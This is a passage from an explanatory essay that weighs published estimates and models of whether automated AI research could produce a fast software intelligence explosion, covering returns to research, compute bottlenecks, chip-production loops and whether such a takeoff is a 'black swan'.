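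Nobody has yet observed AI doing all the research, but r can be estimated from the work of human researchers. If software has improved at a steady rate while the number of researchers grew, the growing effort must have just offset the growing difficulty. In the equation, this means that λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of software, so

r = growth rate of software ÷ growth rate of research effort

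For example, the typical algorithm in computer science became about 28% more efficient each year on large problems, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew about 7% a year. That gives an r of about 4. Most of the other estimates below come from Epoch AI, as reported by Forethought. The language model estimate comes from a list of published estimates in Tadepalli's October 2026 paper.

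| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) |
| Data needed for reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Language models | 1.9 (1.1 to 3.2) |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Most of these estimates are above 1, but applying them to an AI company with a fixed supply of chips requires a large extrapolation. Forethought first raised its estimate to between 1 and 4, because most of the figures leave out new abilities and improvements made after the main training run. It then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers were getting more computing power every year when the historical gains were made, and that may explain some of the gains. Both adjustments are largely guesses, and each could change r by a factor of about two, which is enough to turn an accelerating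 loop into a fading one.

The data are also mismatched because the image recognition estimate is for the cost of training a system, while the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the cost of inference. The two costs have often fallen together, but one could fall without the other.

### How big and how fast?

A second report, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), simulates what happens after AI can do all of a company's AI research. It defines this point as the moment when the company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, so research labour increases 900-fold. Chips stay fixed, and nobody pauses to understand the new systems or check that they are safe. Each simulation draws three main numbers at random:

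- The immediate speed-up in software progress, from 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. This is far below 900 because researchers duplicate work and still share the same chips for experiments. It rests partly on a survey of five AI researchers, who expected overall AI progress to become between 2 and 20 times faster.
- The returns to research, with r from 0.4 to 3.6 and a median of 1.2.
- The distance to the ceiling, from 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. As software gets closer to it, r falls in equal steps to zero.

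The simulations give these rough probabilities:

| Progress at the recent overall rate | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | 60% | 40% |
| 10 years or more | 20% | 10% |

About three years passed between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, and here the starting system already matches top researchers. If a jump of that size would make it far superhuman, the 40% is close to Forethought's probability of a fast takeoff, assuming full automation and no deliberate slowdown. Forethought calls its result an intermediate view. It thinks progress could easily be three times faster over a year and might be ten times faster, but that thirty times faster would require a major paradigm change.

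The percentages are less informative than they seem. Forethought spread r evenly on a logarithmic scale between 0.4 and 3.6, which puts 58% of the distribution above 1, the threshold for acceleration. Its estimate of about a 60% chance that progress accelerates after the initial jump therefore just reflects the range it chose. Forethought itself calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and puts little faith in the specific numbers.

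Most of the speed in a typical run comes from the initial jump, and the feedback adds less than the word "explosion" suggests. If r starts at 1.2 and the ceiling is ten orders of magnitude away, or about 33 doublings, each doubling lowers r by about 0.036. After six doublings, r is below 1 and progress slows. But Forethought assumes that software has recently doubled every three months, and the initial eightfold speed-up cuts that to 11 days, so software still improves a lot even as progress slows. Doubling every three months is a fast estimate, equal to 16-fold a year, while Anson Ho's best guess was tenfold and the usual estimate is threefold.

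### The time each round takes

The research equation treats improvement as continuous, as if every new idea immediately made the researchers more productive. In practice, somebody first has to design a new model, train it and put it to work. Ord compares this with the feedback between a microphone and its loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to get back to the microphone, so the volume rises in steps of that length. In AI development, a step can last months.

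In August 2026, Ord worked out how these steps affect the mathematics. He calls the time taken by one round of the loop the generation time. Growth can reach a vertical asymptote, the point at which the equation gives infinity, only if infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period. The generation time must therefore approach zero quickly enough for the total time to be finite. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 years and so on meet this condition because they add up to two years. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 years and so on also approach zero, but their sum grows without limit, so only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date.

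Whether a system's ability reaches infinity in finite time depends more on how long each round of improvement takes than on how much each round adds. If infinitely many rounds fit into two years, adding the same fixed amount each time is enough. But no finite gain per round can get there if every round takes at least a month. A system that squared its ability every month, going from 2 to 4 to 16 to 256, would outgrow any exponential, but its ability would still be finite on every date.

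In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described an early example of accelerating self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling of speed took two years, the AI systems would then think twice as fast and finish the next doubling in one year and the one after that in six months. Computer speed would become infinite after four years. This acceleration fails in practice because a chip factory cannot produce a new generation of chips in an hour, however fast its designers think.

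Training runs also take time. Forethought replies that a company could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten them. If training became 30 times more efficient, for example, the next run could take a third of the time and still use ten times the effective compute. Ord accepts that generation times could fall a long way but thinks it very unlikely that they can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops, such as an AI system rewriting the software around it, take only seconds. But they improve only a small part of the system and would probably stop producing gains if the model itself stayed the same.

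If each round of improvement takes at least a month and at most doubles efficiency, this changes the accelerating case, in which successive doublings take 12, 8.5, 6 months and so on. The first eight doublings still take about 38 months in total. After that, efficiency doubles once a month, so growth is exponential and does not become infinite at month 41. Doubling every month is still a 4,096-fold gain in a year.

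Ord's result is therefore a strong argument against a literal singularity, with infinite growth, which he doubts anyone in the field expects, but a weak argument against a fast takeoff. He finds it plausible that progress would accelerate as research moves from human speed to machine speed, then grow exponentially at a very fast rate, then plateau. He also points out that if AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, the world would still get a decade of progress every year.

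### A condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Forethought and Ord are mainly concerned with what happens once AI does the research. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists who released their paper in July 2026 and revised it in September, looked for a condition that people could check earlier, while humans still do part of the work. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI alone would keep speeding up progress, with no growth in the number of human researchers or chips. It requires

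returns to research × effect of capability on research × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

Each factor is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. As before, r is the returns to research, which Cunningham and colleagues set to 1 because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year.

They measure capability with Epoch AI's combined benchmark index. Judging by past models, doubling software efficiency raises the index by about 4.5 points. For the loop to continue, that 4.5-point gain has to double research effort, which then doubles efficiency again. That is roughly 15% more research effort for each point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

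The gain so far appears to have been well short of 15% a point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI made programmers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain from Claude Mythos Preview. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback has probably been too weak to sustain itself but is getting stronger.

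Other estimates could strengthen or reverse that conclusion. The fourfold gain is probably an exaggeration, and with Ryan Greenblatt's guess of 1.55 the figure falls to about 3% a point. But r might be higher than 1. If software efficiency has been growing tenfold a year, as Ho estimates, r rises to about 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7%, which 9% would exceed.

An average over 16 points is also weak evidence about the latest models. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a rise from a fourfold to a 12-fold gain. If those reports are accurate, the models responsible would have to score at least seven points higher than Mythos Preview to keep the effect below 15% a point. The reports are too imprecise to establish whether the effect has reached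 that threshold, but they suggest it might be close.

Feedback too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress considerably. At 9% a point, the product of the three factors is about 0.56. Suppose a company doubles its research staff and its chips, which in time doubles its software efficiency. The better AI then adds 0.56 of a doubling to research effort, the resulting improvement adds another 0.32, and so on. In total, efficiency doubles 2.3 times instead of once. As long as the company keeps growing, its progress would eventually be about 2.3 times as fast as without AI. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled is therefore compatible with a loop that would fade if the hiring and chip purchases stopped.

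Ord warns that a measurement against any such threshold covers only a small part of the process, while acceleration depends on how the returns behave over the whole of it. A product above 1 today is therefore evidence for an explosion, and a product below 1 is evidence against it, but neither is conclusive.

### Growth spurts

Cunningham and colleagues think AI will very likely be better at improving some parts of model training than others, and they show how this can produce a growth spurt that meets the condition for a while and then ends. If a company's computation is split equally between two processes and AI can improve only one, Amdahl's law implies that overall efficiency can at most double.

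A spurt can also end because the part that AI improves has limited room for improvement, as utilisation does. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in writing inference code, and less in designing new architectures. The published gains from AlphaEvolve fit this expectation well.

This is the bounded-speedup view in the terms of growth economics. If the loop produces only a spurt of progress, AI's contribution should stay concentrated in work like kernels and scheduling, and overall progress should slow as those gains run out. If AI begins to supply better training methods and data at a similar rate, the bottleneck moves and the spurt can continue.

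The acceleration might also be narrow, if AI improves faster at finding algorithms than at work without clear answers. Capabilities that help AI research would then improve much faster than the ones that matter to the rest of the economy. There are also slower loops, in which better AI brings in more revenue that developers can spend on chips and data.

Two of the economists work at METR, and in a research note they call their calibration a very loose first draft. They list several ways an acceleration might fade, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They say METR "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

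### Cheaper work and a wider range of work

Tadepalli doubts that any number of mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one, and divides AI's contribution to research into capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is the amount of research that a given stock of chips produces on those tasks.

A software intelligence explosion needs returns above 1 in both channels, and the weaker one limits its speed. If people still have to do a fifth of the work, Amdahl's law limits the speedup to fivefold, however efficient AI becomes at the rest. If AI can do nearly everything but never becomes more efficient, the company has a fixed number of automated researchers, whose progress slows as ideas get harder to find.

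The efficiency return is the same kind of ratio as r. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and the research staff of leading companies about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithms of these growth factors is 1.07, just above the threshold.

To estimate the capability return, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, because nobody has a full list of research tasks. He assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer. From the spread of task lengths in METR's test suite, he calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only humans could do before. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes slightly less than half of that growth to software. This gives a capability return of 3.45, far above the threshold.

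Both estimates are very uncertain, so Tadepalli drew the inputs at random 200,000 times:

| Which returns are above 1 | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both (an explosion) | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

The 49% is the share of draws from ranges that Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence, and he stresses that it is not the probability of an explosion. He has more confidence in another result, that efficiency is the weaker channel in 80% of draws. Efficiency can be the weaker channel without failing, though, and its return falls below 1 in only 44% of draws.

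The capability estimate may be too high. METR's horizon comes from software and research tasks that a computer can mostly check, and models have made less progress on tasks that need judgement. If much of AI research needs judgement, models with longer horizons would automate less of it than Tadepalli assumes, and capability could be the bottleneck. The efficiency estimate may be too low, because he pooled a direct measurement of inference costs, which fell about 3.2-fold a year, with three less relevant figures. The direct measurement alone would give a return of about 1.4.

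Tadepalli's model also leaves out the chips needed for experiments. It does not cover full automation, because some work always remains for humans.

Tadepalli gives "efficiency" an unusually broad meaning. If a new model writes better code than the last one at the same cost, he counts that as efficiency, because AI could already do the task. He would even count an AI with better research judgement than any human as more efficient at choosing research directions. This channel includes better data and training methods as well as better utilisation, quantisation and sparsity, so the finding that efficiency is the weaker channel doesn't mean that an explosion depends on faster kernels.

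This is one way the bounded-speedup view could be right even if AI becomes very good at research. A 25-fold saving would let a company run 25 times as many automated researchers, but that gain could not be repeated. If savings of this kind made up much of the recent growth in efficiency, that growth would slow as they ran out. If the efficiency return fell only about 7% from Tadepalli's central estimate, it would drop below 1, and the explosion would fade no matter how many tasks AI had learned to do. The view still needs evidence that better methods and data could not replace these savings as a source of efficiency growth, and the fact that hardware waste is finite is not evidence of that.

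### Starting speed

A return (r) slightly above 1 supports the fast-takeoff view less than it might seem to. The table uses the simple research equation with λ = 1 and shows how long ten doublings of software would take for three values of r and two starting speeds. Ten doublings are about a 1,000-fold increase, which Forethought equates to three years of recent progress.

| r | First doubling takes 12 months | First doubling takes 11 days |
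|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (fading) | 53 years | 19 months |
| 1.07 (Tadepalli's central estimate for efficiency) | 8 years | 3 months |
| 2 (strongly accelerating) | 3.3 years | 5 weeks |

An r of 1.07 technically leads to an explosion, but if the first doubling takes a year, the first ten take eight years, compared with ten under steady exponential growth. If the first doubling takes 11 days, which is Forethought's median case, even a fading loop, with r below 1, gets through ten doublings in 19 months. The value of r determines whether growth eventually explodes or fades, but over the first few years the starting speed matters at least as much. That speed depends on how much faster research can go when a company has 900 times the labour but no more chips.

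## Can chips, data and experiments hold the loop back?

In Forethought's example, a company that automates its research gets 900 times the labour but no more chips. Its automated researchers would have a vast number of ideas but would still need chips to test them, because nobody can reliably tell from theory whether a new optimiser or a new mix of training text will improve a model. Researchers have to train a model with the change and look at the result. Once every chip is busy with a well-chosen experiment, more researchers may add very little. Because ideas get harder to find, the same number of experiments also yields less and less over time.

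Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) counts compute bottlenecks among the strongest objections to an explosion driven by software alone. The strength of the objection depends on how well thinking can replace computation.

### The elasticity of substitution

If a taxi firm has one car, a second driver on the same shift is useless. If a farm has too few tractors, extra workers can do some of the work by hand. Economists describe the difference with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero for the taxi firm and higher for the farm. A common formula, with today's labour and computation both set to 1 and given equal weight, is

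speed of progress = (½ × computation^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where ρ (rho) = 1 − 1 ÷ elasticity. At an elasticity of exactly 1, this becomes √(labour × computation), the formula that Cotra used.

Suppose a company gets 100 times the labour and no more computation. At an elasticity of 1, progress becomes √100 = 10 times as fast. At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1, and the speed is

1 ÷ (½ + ½ ÷ 100) = 1.98

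Infinite labour would remove only the second term in the brackets, so progress could never more than double.

| Elasticity | Speed with 100 times the labour | Speed with 900 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 4.8 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 30 | none |
| 2 | 30 | 240 | none |

Forethought's median guess for the jump at full automation is eightfold, which lies between the second and third rows. The ceiling also depends on the weights. At an elasticity of 0.5, the ceiling is 1 divided by the weight on computation, so it falls to 1.5 if that weight is two thirds and rises to 4 if the weight is a quarter.

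In the model from Whitfill and Wu (2025), *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, an elasticity below 1 allows an explosion only under a condition that would also let a fixed human staff cause one. Whitfill and Wu find that condition fairly implausible, so whether an explosion is plausible in their model depends heavily on whether the elasticity is above or below 1.

### Two answers from the same data

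People who apply the formula to AI have mostly taken the elasticity from research outside AI. Researchers at Epoch AI cited an estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing, which implies a ceiling of about 6. Forethought puts the range of economic estimates at roughly 0.45 to 0.87, which implies ceilings from about 2 to about 100. The ratio of labour to capital often varies only about twofold in the data behind such estimates, which makes them a poor basis for predicting the effect of a 900-fold rise. The estimates also describe adding more workers, whereas an AI company would also get cleverer and faster ones.

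Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity at AI companies directly, using figures on staff, wages and computation for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They inferred how well computation substitutes for staff from how much more of it companies used per employee as it became cheaper relative to wages. A company that needs both in fixed proportions would barely change the mix. Computation became far cheaper, and companies bought so much more of it that the estimated elasticity was 2.58. At that value, a company uses six times as much computation per employee when the price of computation relative to wages halves.

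They then repeated the analysis, counting experiments instead of raw computation. As models grow, realistic tests of new ideas may have to grow too, so they measured research computation in units of the company's largest training runs. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the taxi firm's value.

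The two versions give different results because one uses the price of a single operation, which fell, and the other uses the price of a full-sized experiment, which rose because training runs grew so quickly. Companies meanwhile spent a growing share of their research money on computation. If the price was falling, this suggests that they can substitute computation for other research inputs. If it was rising, this suggests that they can't do without computation.

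| Version of the test | Counting computation | Counting full-sized experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All four companies | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different price of computation | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The data cannot show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computation, so they assumed it was always a third of training computation, the ratio a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. If the true ratio was different but constant, the estimates would not be affected. If it changed over time, both could be wrong, the second badly so, because assuming a constant ratio implies that the number of full-sized experiments never changes. Epoch AI has since estimated that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development computation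 in 2024, which would make research computation nine times training computation, not a third of it.

In the last row of the table, a different way of pricing computation moves the first estimate from far above 1 to just below it. The paper describes the results as qualitatively similar, but this change deserves more attention. It matters less in practice than it sounds, because an elasticity of 0.89 with equal weights still allows progress to become about 300 times faster. Both researchers later co-wrote a paper with Cunningham and colleagues that describes the findings as inconclusive.

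A second analysis assumes that the elasticity is 1 instead of estimating it. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate from spending patterns that computation accounts for about two thirds of research input. If the stock of chips is fixed, that part can't grow, so the return to research (r) falls to a third of its usual value. Their central estimate of r for language models drops from 1.9 to about 0.6, and a loop that would have accelerated fades, even though compute sets no ceiling on progress when the elasticity is 1.

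Their inputs are weak as well. The estimate of 1.9 measures research effort by the number of published papers on language processing, which misses ideas borrowed from other fields, such as computer vision. A second approach uses OpenAI's staff and computation and gives a return of only about 1, even before the cut to a third. But it leaves out the academic work OpenAI's researchers build on. Including academia, where staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly, would raise that estimate. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), which Whitfill co-wrote, goes further and treats computation for experiments as the only input to algorithmic progress. As the paper acknowledges, this assumption rules out a software explosion, so its forecasts are not evidence against one.

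Ho and Whitfill suggest getting better evidence by giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they discover. Cunningham and colleagues propose a cheaper alternative, asking research managers to estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computation, or both.

### More results from the same chips

Researchers can learn more from the same amount of computation by choosing better experiments. If better judgement raises the share of experiments that lead to an improvement from 1 in 20 to 1 in 5, the same chips produce four times as many improvements. Researchers can also stop a failing run early, or design one run that answers several questions. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every employee were as good as the best one. The guess is about a hypothetical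 company, but it suggests that these researchers don't think chips alone determine how fast research moves.

Choosing what to pursue may be the hardest part of AI research to automate. Two participants interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argued that AI systems can easily produce many ideas but that telling good ones from bad is difficult. Models show signs of improving at this. Anthropic compared its models with human researchers on choosing the next step in AI research. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the 2025 models. This is a useful advantage, but far short of a fourfold gain in the success rate.

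Researchers can also run smaller experiments. If results from a model a thousandth of the full size carry over to the full model, the computation needed for one full-sized test is enough for a thousand small ones. Forethought points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of chips, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen over the past decade, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. This argument is weaker than it looks because, as Gundlach and colleagues found, much of the measured progress came from the Transformer's growing advantage at larger scales, which would have continued even if researchers had tested very little.

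However, companies may have found algorithms that favour large runs because they kept making their runs larger and had little reason to look for other kinds. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI system with a fixed stock of chips might search for methods that suit small runs, as academic laboratories do now.

### How a one-off saving feeds the loop

Efficiency gains also make each experiment cheaper. Suppose a company can run 40 experiments a month, each of which trains a model to some fixed level of ability. If utilisation, precision and sparsity together save 25-fold, the same chips can run 1,000. With 100 times the labour and an elasticity of 0.5, the speed of progress becomes

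1 ÷ (½ ÷ 25 + ½ ÷ 100) = 40

Without the saving, the speed was 1.98. The saving raises the ceiling from 2 to 50. At an elasticity of 1, it raises the speed only from 10 to 50, so it helps most where the shortage of computation is worst. Savings from better engineering are bounded, but they can therefore contribute more than a 25-fold gain in efficiency, because they can also speed up the search for better algorithms and data, which have no such limit.

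A company that already runs its chips well would gain much less. The earlier estimate for a company like DeepSeek after good engineering was a 2.2-fold gain, which would raise the speed from 2 to 4.3. The benefit also shrinks if researchers have to test ideas at the size of the company's largest model. A company that uses the 25-fold saving to build a larger model can't run any more full-sized tests than before. To run more, it would have to keep its models the same size for a while and use the saving for experiments.

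The company could also give experiments some of the chips that run its automated researchers. This example assumes that researchers and experiments start with equal numbers of chips. With 100 times the labour and an elasticity of 0.5, switching off half of the researchers would slow progress by only about 1%. Giving their chips to experiments would then raise the speed from 2 to 2.9.

Better algorithms keep reducing the compute each experiment needs after the hardware savings have run out. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process*, a LessWrong post, presents this as the main objection to the debate about elasticity. The formula describes how labour and computation combine at one moment, while an explosion depends on how accumulated ideas make the same chips more productive over time. If an improvement doubles both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments, research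 effort doubles at *any* elasticity, so Ho and Whitfill's cut to a third no longer applies and the loop depends on r again.

That argument assumes that the compute needed for training and for inference falls together. If the compute needed per experiment falls more slowly than the compute needed to run an AI researcher, and the elasticity of substitution between experiments and researchers is below 1, experiments eventually limit the rate of progress.

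Forethought concludes that the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1. In that range, a shortage of computation hardly matters until AI labour exceeds human labour by several orders of magnitude. Davidson, who wrote the note, bases this conclusion partly on his view that low ceilings are implausible, which he reached after discussing with AI researchers what unlimited labour could do. That view gives a sceptic who thinks the ceiling is about six no reason to change their mind, as Davidson more or less concedes. He estimates a 10 to 40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year despite the bottleneck.

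### Time, data and the physical world

Some experiments have to happen in order because each depends on the result of the one before. If 12 such experiments take a week each, the sequence takes 12 weeks with one researcher or a million. Ho and Whitfill criticise the standard research equation for ignoring this. Taken literally, the equation allows almost unlimited progress in five minutes if a company adds enough researchers.

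Training a leading model takes about three months, according to Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). At that pace, a fast takeoff lasting a few months would include only one or two new models trained from scratch. Fine-tuning an existing model is much quicker. A 25-fold saving, used entirely to shorten the training run, would reduce three months to less than four days, while the well-run company's 2.2-fold saving would reduce it only to six weeks. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that there is no direct evidence on how much slow processes like this would hold back progress.

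Data limits some areas more than others. It came up as a constraint in five of the interviews with AI researchers, and one participant said that it "determines the ceiling of where self-improvement can get you". But AI research can produce much of its own data, because an agent can change a training program, run it, and learn within hours whether the change helped.

Fields that depend on the physical world can't speed up in the same way. A drug trial has to wait to see whether patients recover, however well an AI designed it. AI research takes place almost entirely inside computers, so this slow feedback would not stop the software loop, but it could leave the resulting systems better at some tasks than others. They might far surpass people at writing training code but lack the data to run a steelworks much better than an experienced engineer.

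### Lossy self-improvement

In *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert combines several of these obstacles into one forecast. He argues that a runaway loop requires models to keep improving themselves, each model to bring a larger improvement than the last, and the process to lose no efficiency along the way. He expects friction to break these conditions and keep progress close to linear.

The third condition is too strict. Friction lowers the return on each round of research, but the loop fades only if the return drops below 1. Friction that halves the return would make the loop fade if the return started at 1.5 (leaving 0.75), but not if it started at 3 (leaving 1.5). Lambert describes the losses well but does not estimate their size, which the conclusion depends on.

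"Linear" is also ambiguous. In the simple research equation, with no penalty for parallel work, software efficiency grows linearly if r is 0.5, a value lower than almost all the published estimates for AI. But a straight line on Epoch AI's capability index corresponds to exponential growth in effective compute. If Lambert means the index, the forecast is that progress will continue at its present rate, which is much easier to defend.

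The first source of friction is that AI can automate only narrow research. Agents can already lower one number, such as a model's error on a test set, but the best researchers balance many goals at once, and a lower error doesn't always make a model more helpful to users. Lambert says that more than 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1 to 3% of performance, and recalls that "AutoML", an earlier attempt to automate model design, caused excitement but never changed Lambert's own job. METR's finding that models design useless evaluations also supports the view that AI can automate only narrow research. But better data filtering and most of the NanoGPT records show how much trial and error on a single number can achieve.

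Extra agents also duplicate each other's work. Copies of similar models tend to try similar things, and few researchers could think of 300 useful tasks for agents every day. A July 2026 METR test described by Cunningham and colleagues gives this some support. It compared the cost of using agents to speed up NanoGPT training with the cost of using people, which is about $2,500 in labour for each 1% gain. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars. The agents' curve comes from a single run, so a better model or a better way of organising agents might level off much later. The shortage of people to assign tasks would also disappear if AI systems learned to assign them, though Lambert doubts they will.

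The last source of friction is politics, though Lambert doesn't consider it a large one. Lambert thinks a company is unlikely to let AI systems freely use billions of dollars' worth of computers. That depends on what managers choose, and a company might well give AI systems more of its chips if it expected a rival to do so.

All these arguments rest on the "complexity brake", an idea Lambert takes from the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, which holds that the more scientists understand about intelligence, the harder the next step becomes. Allen's evidence included a count of patents per thousand people, which peaked between 1850 and 1900. That shows falling output per person, but technology kept advancing because the number of researchers grew. In a self-improving loop, each advance adds to the supply of researchers. Genewein and colleagues therefore think that rising difficulty may slow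 progress only slightly once research is automated, and call it a strong assumption that millions of artificial researchers would make a negligible difference. They are right, but those researchers could make a very large difference and still not bring about anything close to an explosion.

METR's later estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled fits poorly with a forecast of steady progress, although extra computation may explain part of the doubling. Lambert also expected 2026 to feel like a huge step, and warned that a curve that later flattens looks exponential at first.

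### Loops through chip design and chip factories

All these limits assume a fixed stock of chips. AI could help design better chips, and eventually robots could build more chips. Either would raise the compute limit directly. At an elasticity of 0.5, ten times the computing power makes the ceiling on progress ten times as high. Forethought compares these loops with the software loop, and stresses that its numbers are very rough.

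| Feedback loop | Work that AI has to take over | Main delay | Chance that the loop accelerates by itself | Room to grow, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | months, to train a new model | 50% | 12 |
| Chip technology | chip research and design | many months, to adapt factories and make chips | 65% | 6 |
| Chip production | mining, construction and factory work | years, to build factories | 80% | 5 |

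The slower loops are more likely to accelerate because their returns look better. Historically, each doubling of hardware research effort has led to about five doublings in the computation a dollar buys. That effort includes equipment as well as thought, so the return on thought alone is lower, but Forethought still expects it to exceed 1. In production, twice as many robots can build roughly twice as many robots and factories, and any improvement in their design pushes the return above 1. The last row includes only energy available on Earth. Capturing all of the sun's output would add nine orders of magnitude.

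AI will probably automate these loops later than software research. Much of what chip engineers know is held outside the AI companies and passed from person to person, so there is less data to train a model on. Chip engineers also have to test their ideas on physical chips. Automating factory construction requires capable robots, and robotics has advanced slowly. The percentages do not account for regulation and conflict, which matter more for large construction projects than for software. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

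People already add chips every year, which makes AI progress faster than it would otherwise be. Hardware can make progress accelerate only if the supply of computing power grows at an increasing rate, and that probably requires AI to do much of the work of designing or making chips.

In one scenario that Forethought finds fairly plausible, the software loop runs quickly through about three orders of magnitude and then slows down. The next burst of progress comes later and more slowly, from the chip loops, because the chip industry first has to adapt its factories or build new ones.

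## Is a fast takeoff a black swan?

Estimates of the returns to research and of the compute bottleneck vary so widely that some people give up on predicting a fast takeoff and call it a black swan. The name comes from a European belief that all swans were white, which lasted until travellers saw black ones in Australia. Taleb (2007), in *Prologue to The Black Swan*, gives such an event three attributes:

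- It is an outlier, because nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility.
- It has an extreme impact.
- After it happens, people make up explanations that make it look predictable.

A fast takeoff would easily meet the second condition, extreme impact. It fails the first, unexpectedness, for anyone who follows the subject, because Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965 and AI companies now openly aim to automate their own research. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and 19 others urge governments to prepare for one. A fast takeoff also fails the third condition, an explanation made up only afterwards, because economists have already modeled how one could happen.

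Whether an event is a black swan also depends on the observer. Taleb gives the example of the attacks of September 11, 2001, which were a black swan for the victims but not for the people who planned them. A fast takeoff would surprise most governments far more than it would surprise the AI laboratories. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, held an expert workshop in July 2025, and the resulting report, *When AI Builds AI*, calls automated AI research a potential source of "major strategic surprise". A fast takeoff would also surprise anyone who accepts the sceptical case in Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). Taleb also counts the failure of a highly expected event to happen as a black swan, so an uneventful 2027 would be one for people who feel sure of a takeoff that year.

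Surprise can make such events worse. As Taleb points out, if people had seriously expected the September 11 attacks, airliners would have had locked, bulletproof cockpit doors. Expecting a fast takeoff offers less protection, because some of the people who expect it are trying to bring it about.

Taleb's term "grey swan" fits a fast takeoff better than "black swan". GARP, an association of risk managers, quotes his definition of grey swans as "modelable extreme events", as opposed to unknown unknowns. Earthquakes and stock market crashes are examples, since people can describe roughly how they behave but can't calculate them precisely. A software intelligence explosion is similar because researchers can write down the condition for it but don't know the inputs well enough to tell whether AI research meets it.

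### A sharp takeoff without self-improvement

A true surprise would have to come from something those models leave out. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how brains learn, describes a candidate in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). Anyone who has read the post knows about this possibility, but Byrnes estimates that over 95% of people in AI safety and governance expect language models to lead smoothly to superhuman AI.

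Byrnes thinks that language models are the wrong kind of algorithm, and that the human brain proves a far better one exists. The cortex is a fairly uniform learning system, and the design of the whole brain fits in a small genome. The brain evolved on the African savannah, yet people later used it to invent farming, computers and rockets. In his view, companies make up for the lack of such an algorithm, which he calls a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", with huge amounts of computation and engineering. He guesses that once someone finds it, training an AI with human abilities will take 1,000 times less computation than language models took in 2022.

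Byrnes expects only 0 to 30 person-years of research between the first impressive version and far superhuman AI. A team of 30 could do that in a year. Language models become useful quickly by imitating human text, but imitation stops working near the limits of human knowledge. A brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did in Go. Byrnes argues that any obstacle that could keep it from becoming superhuman would already have kept it from becoming useful, so the hard part would be over before most people noticed the new design. He expects the whole transition to take zero to two years, and thinks it might happen within a single training run.

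Self-improvement plays little part in this. Byrnes uses a rough formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

rate of improvement = effort ÷ difficulty

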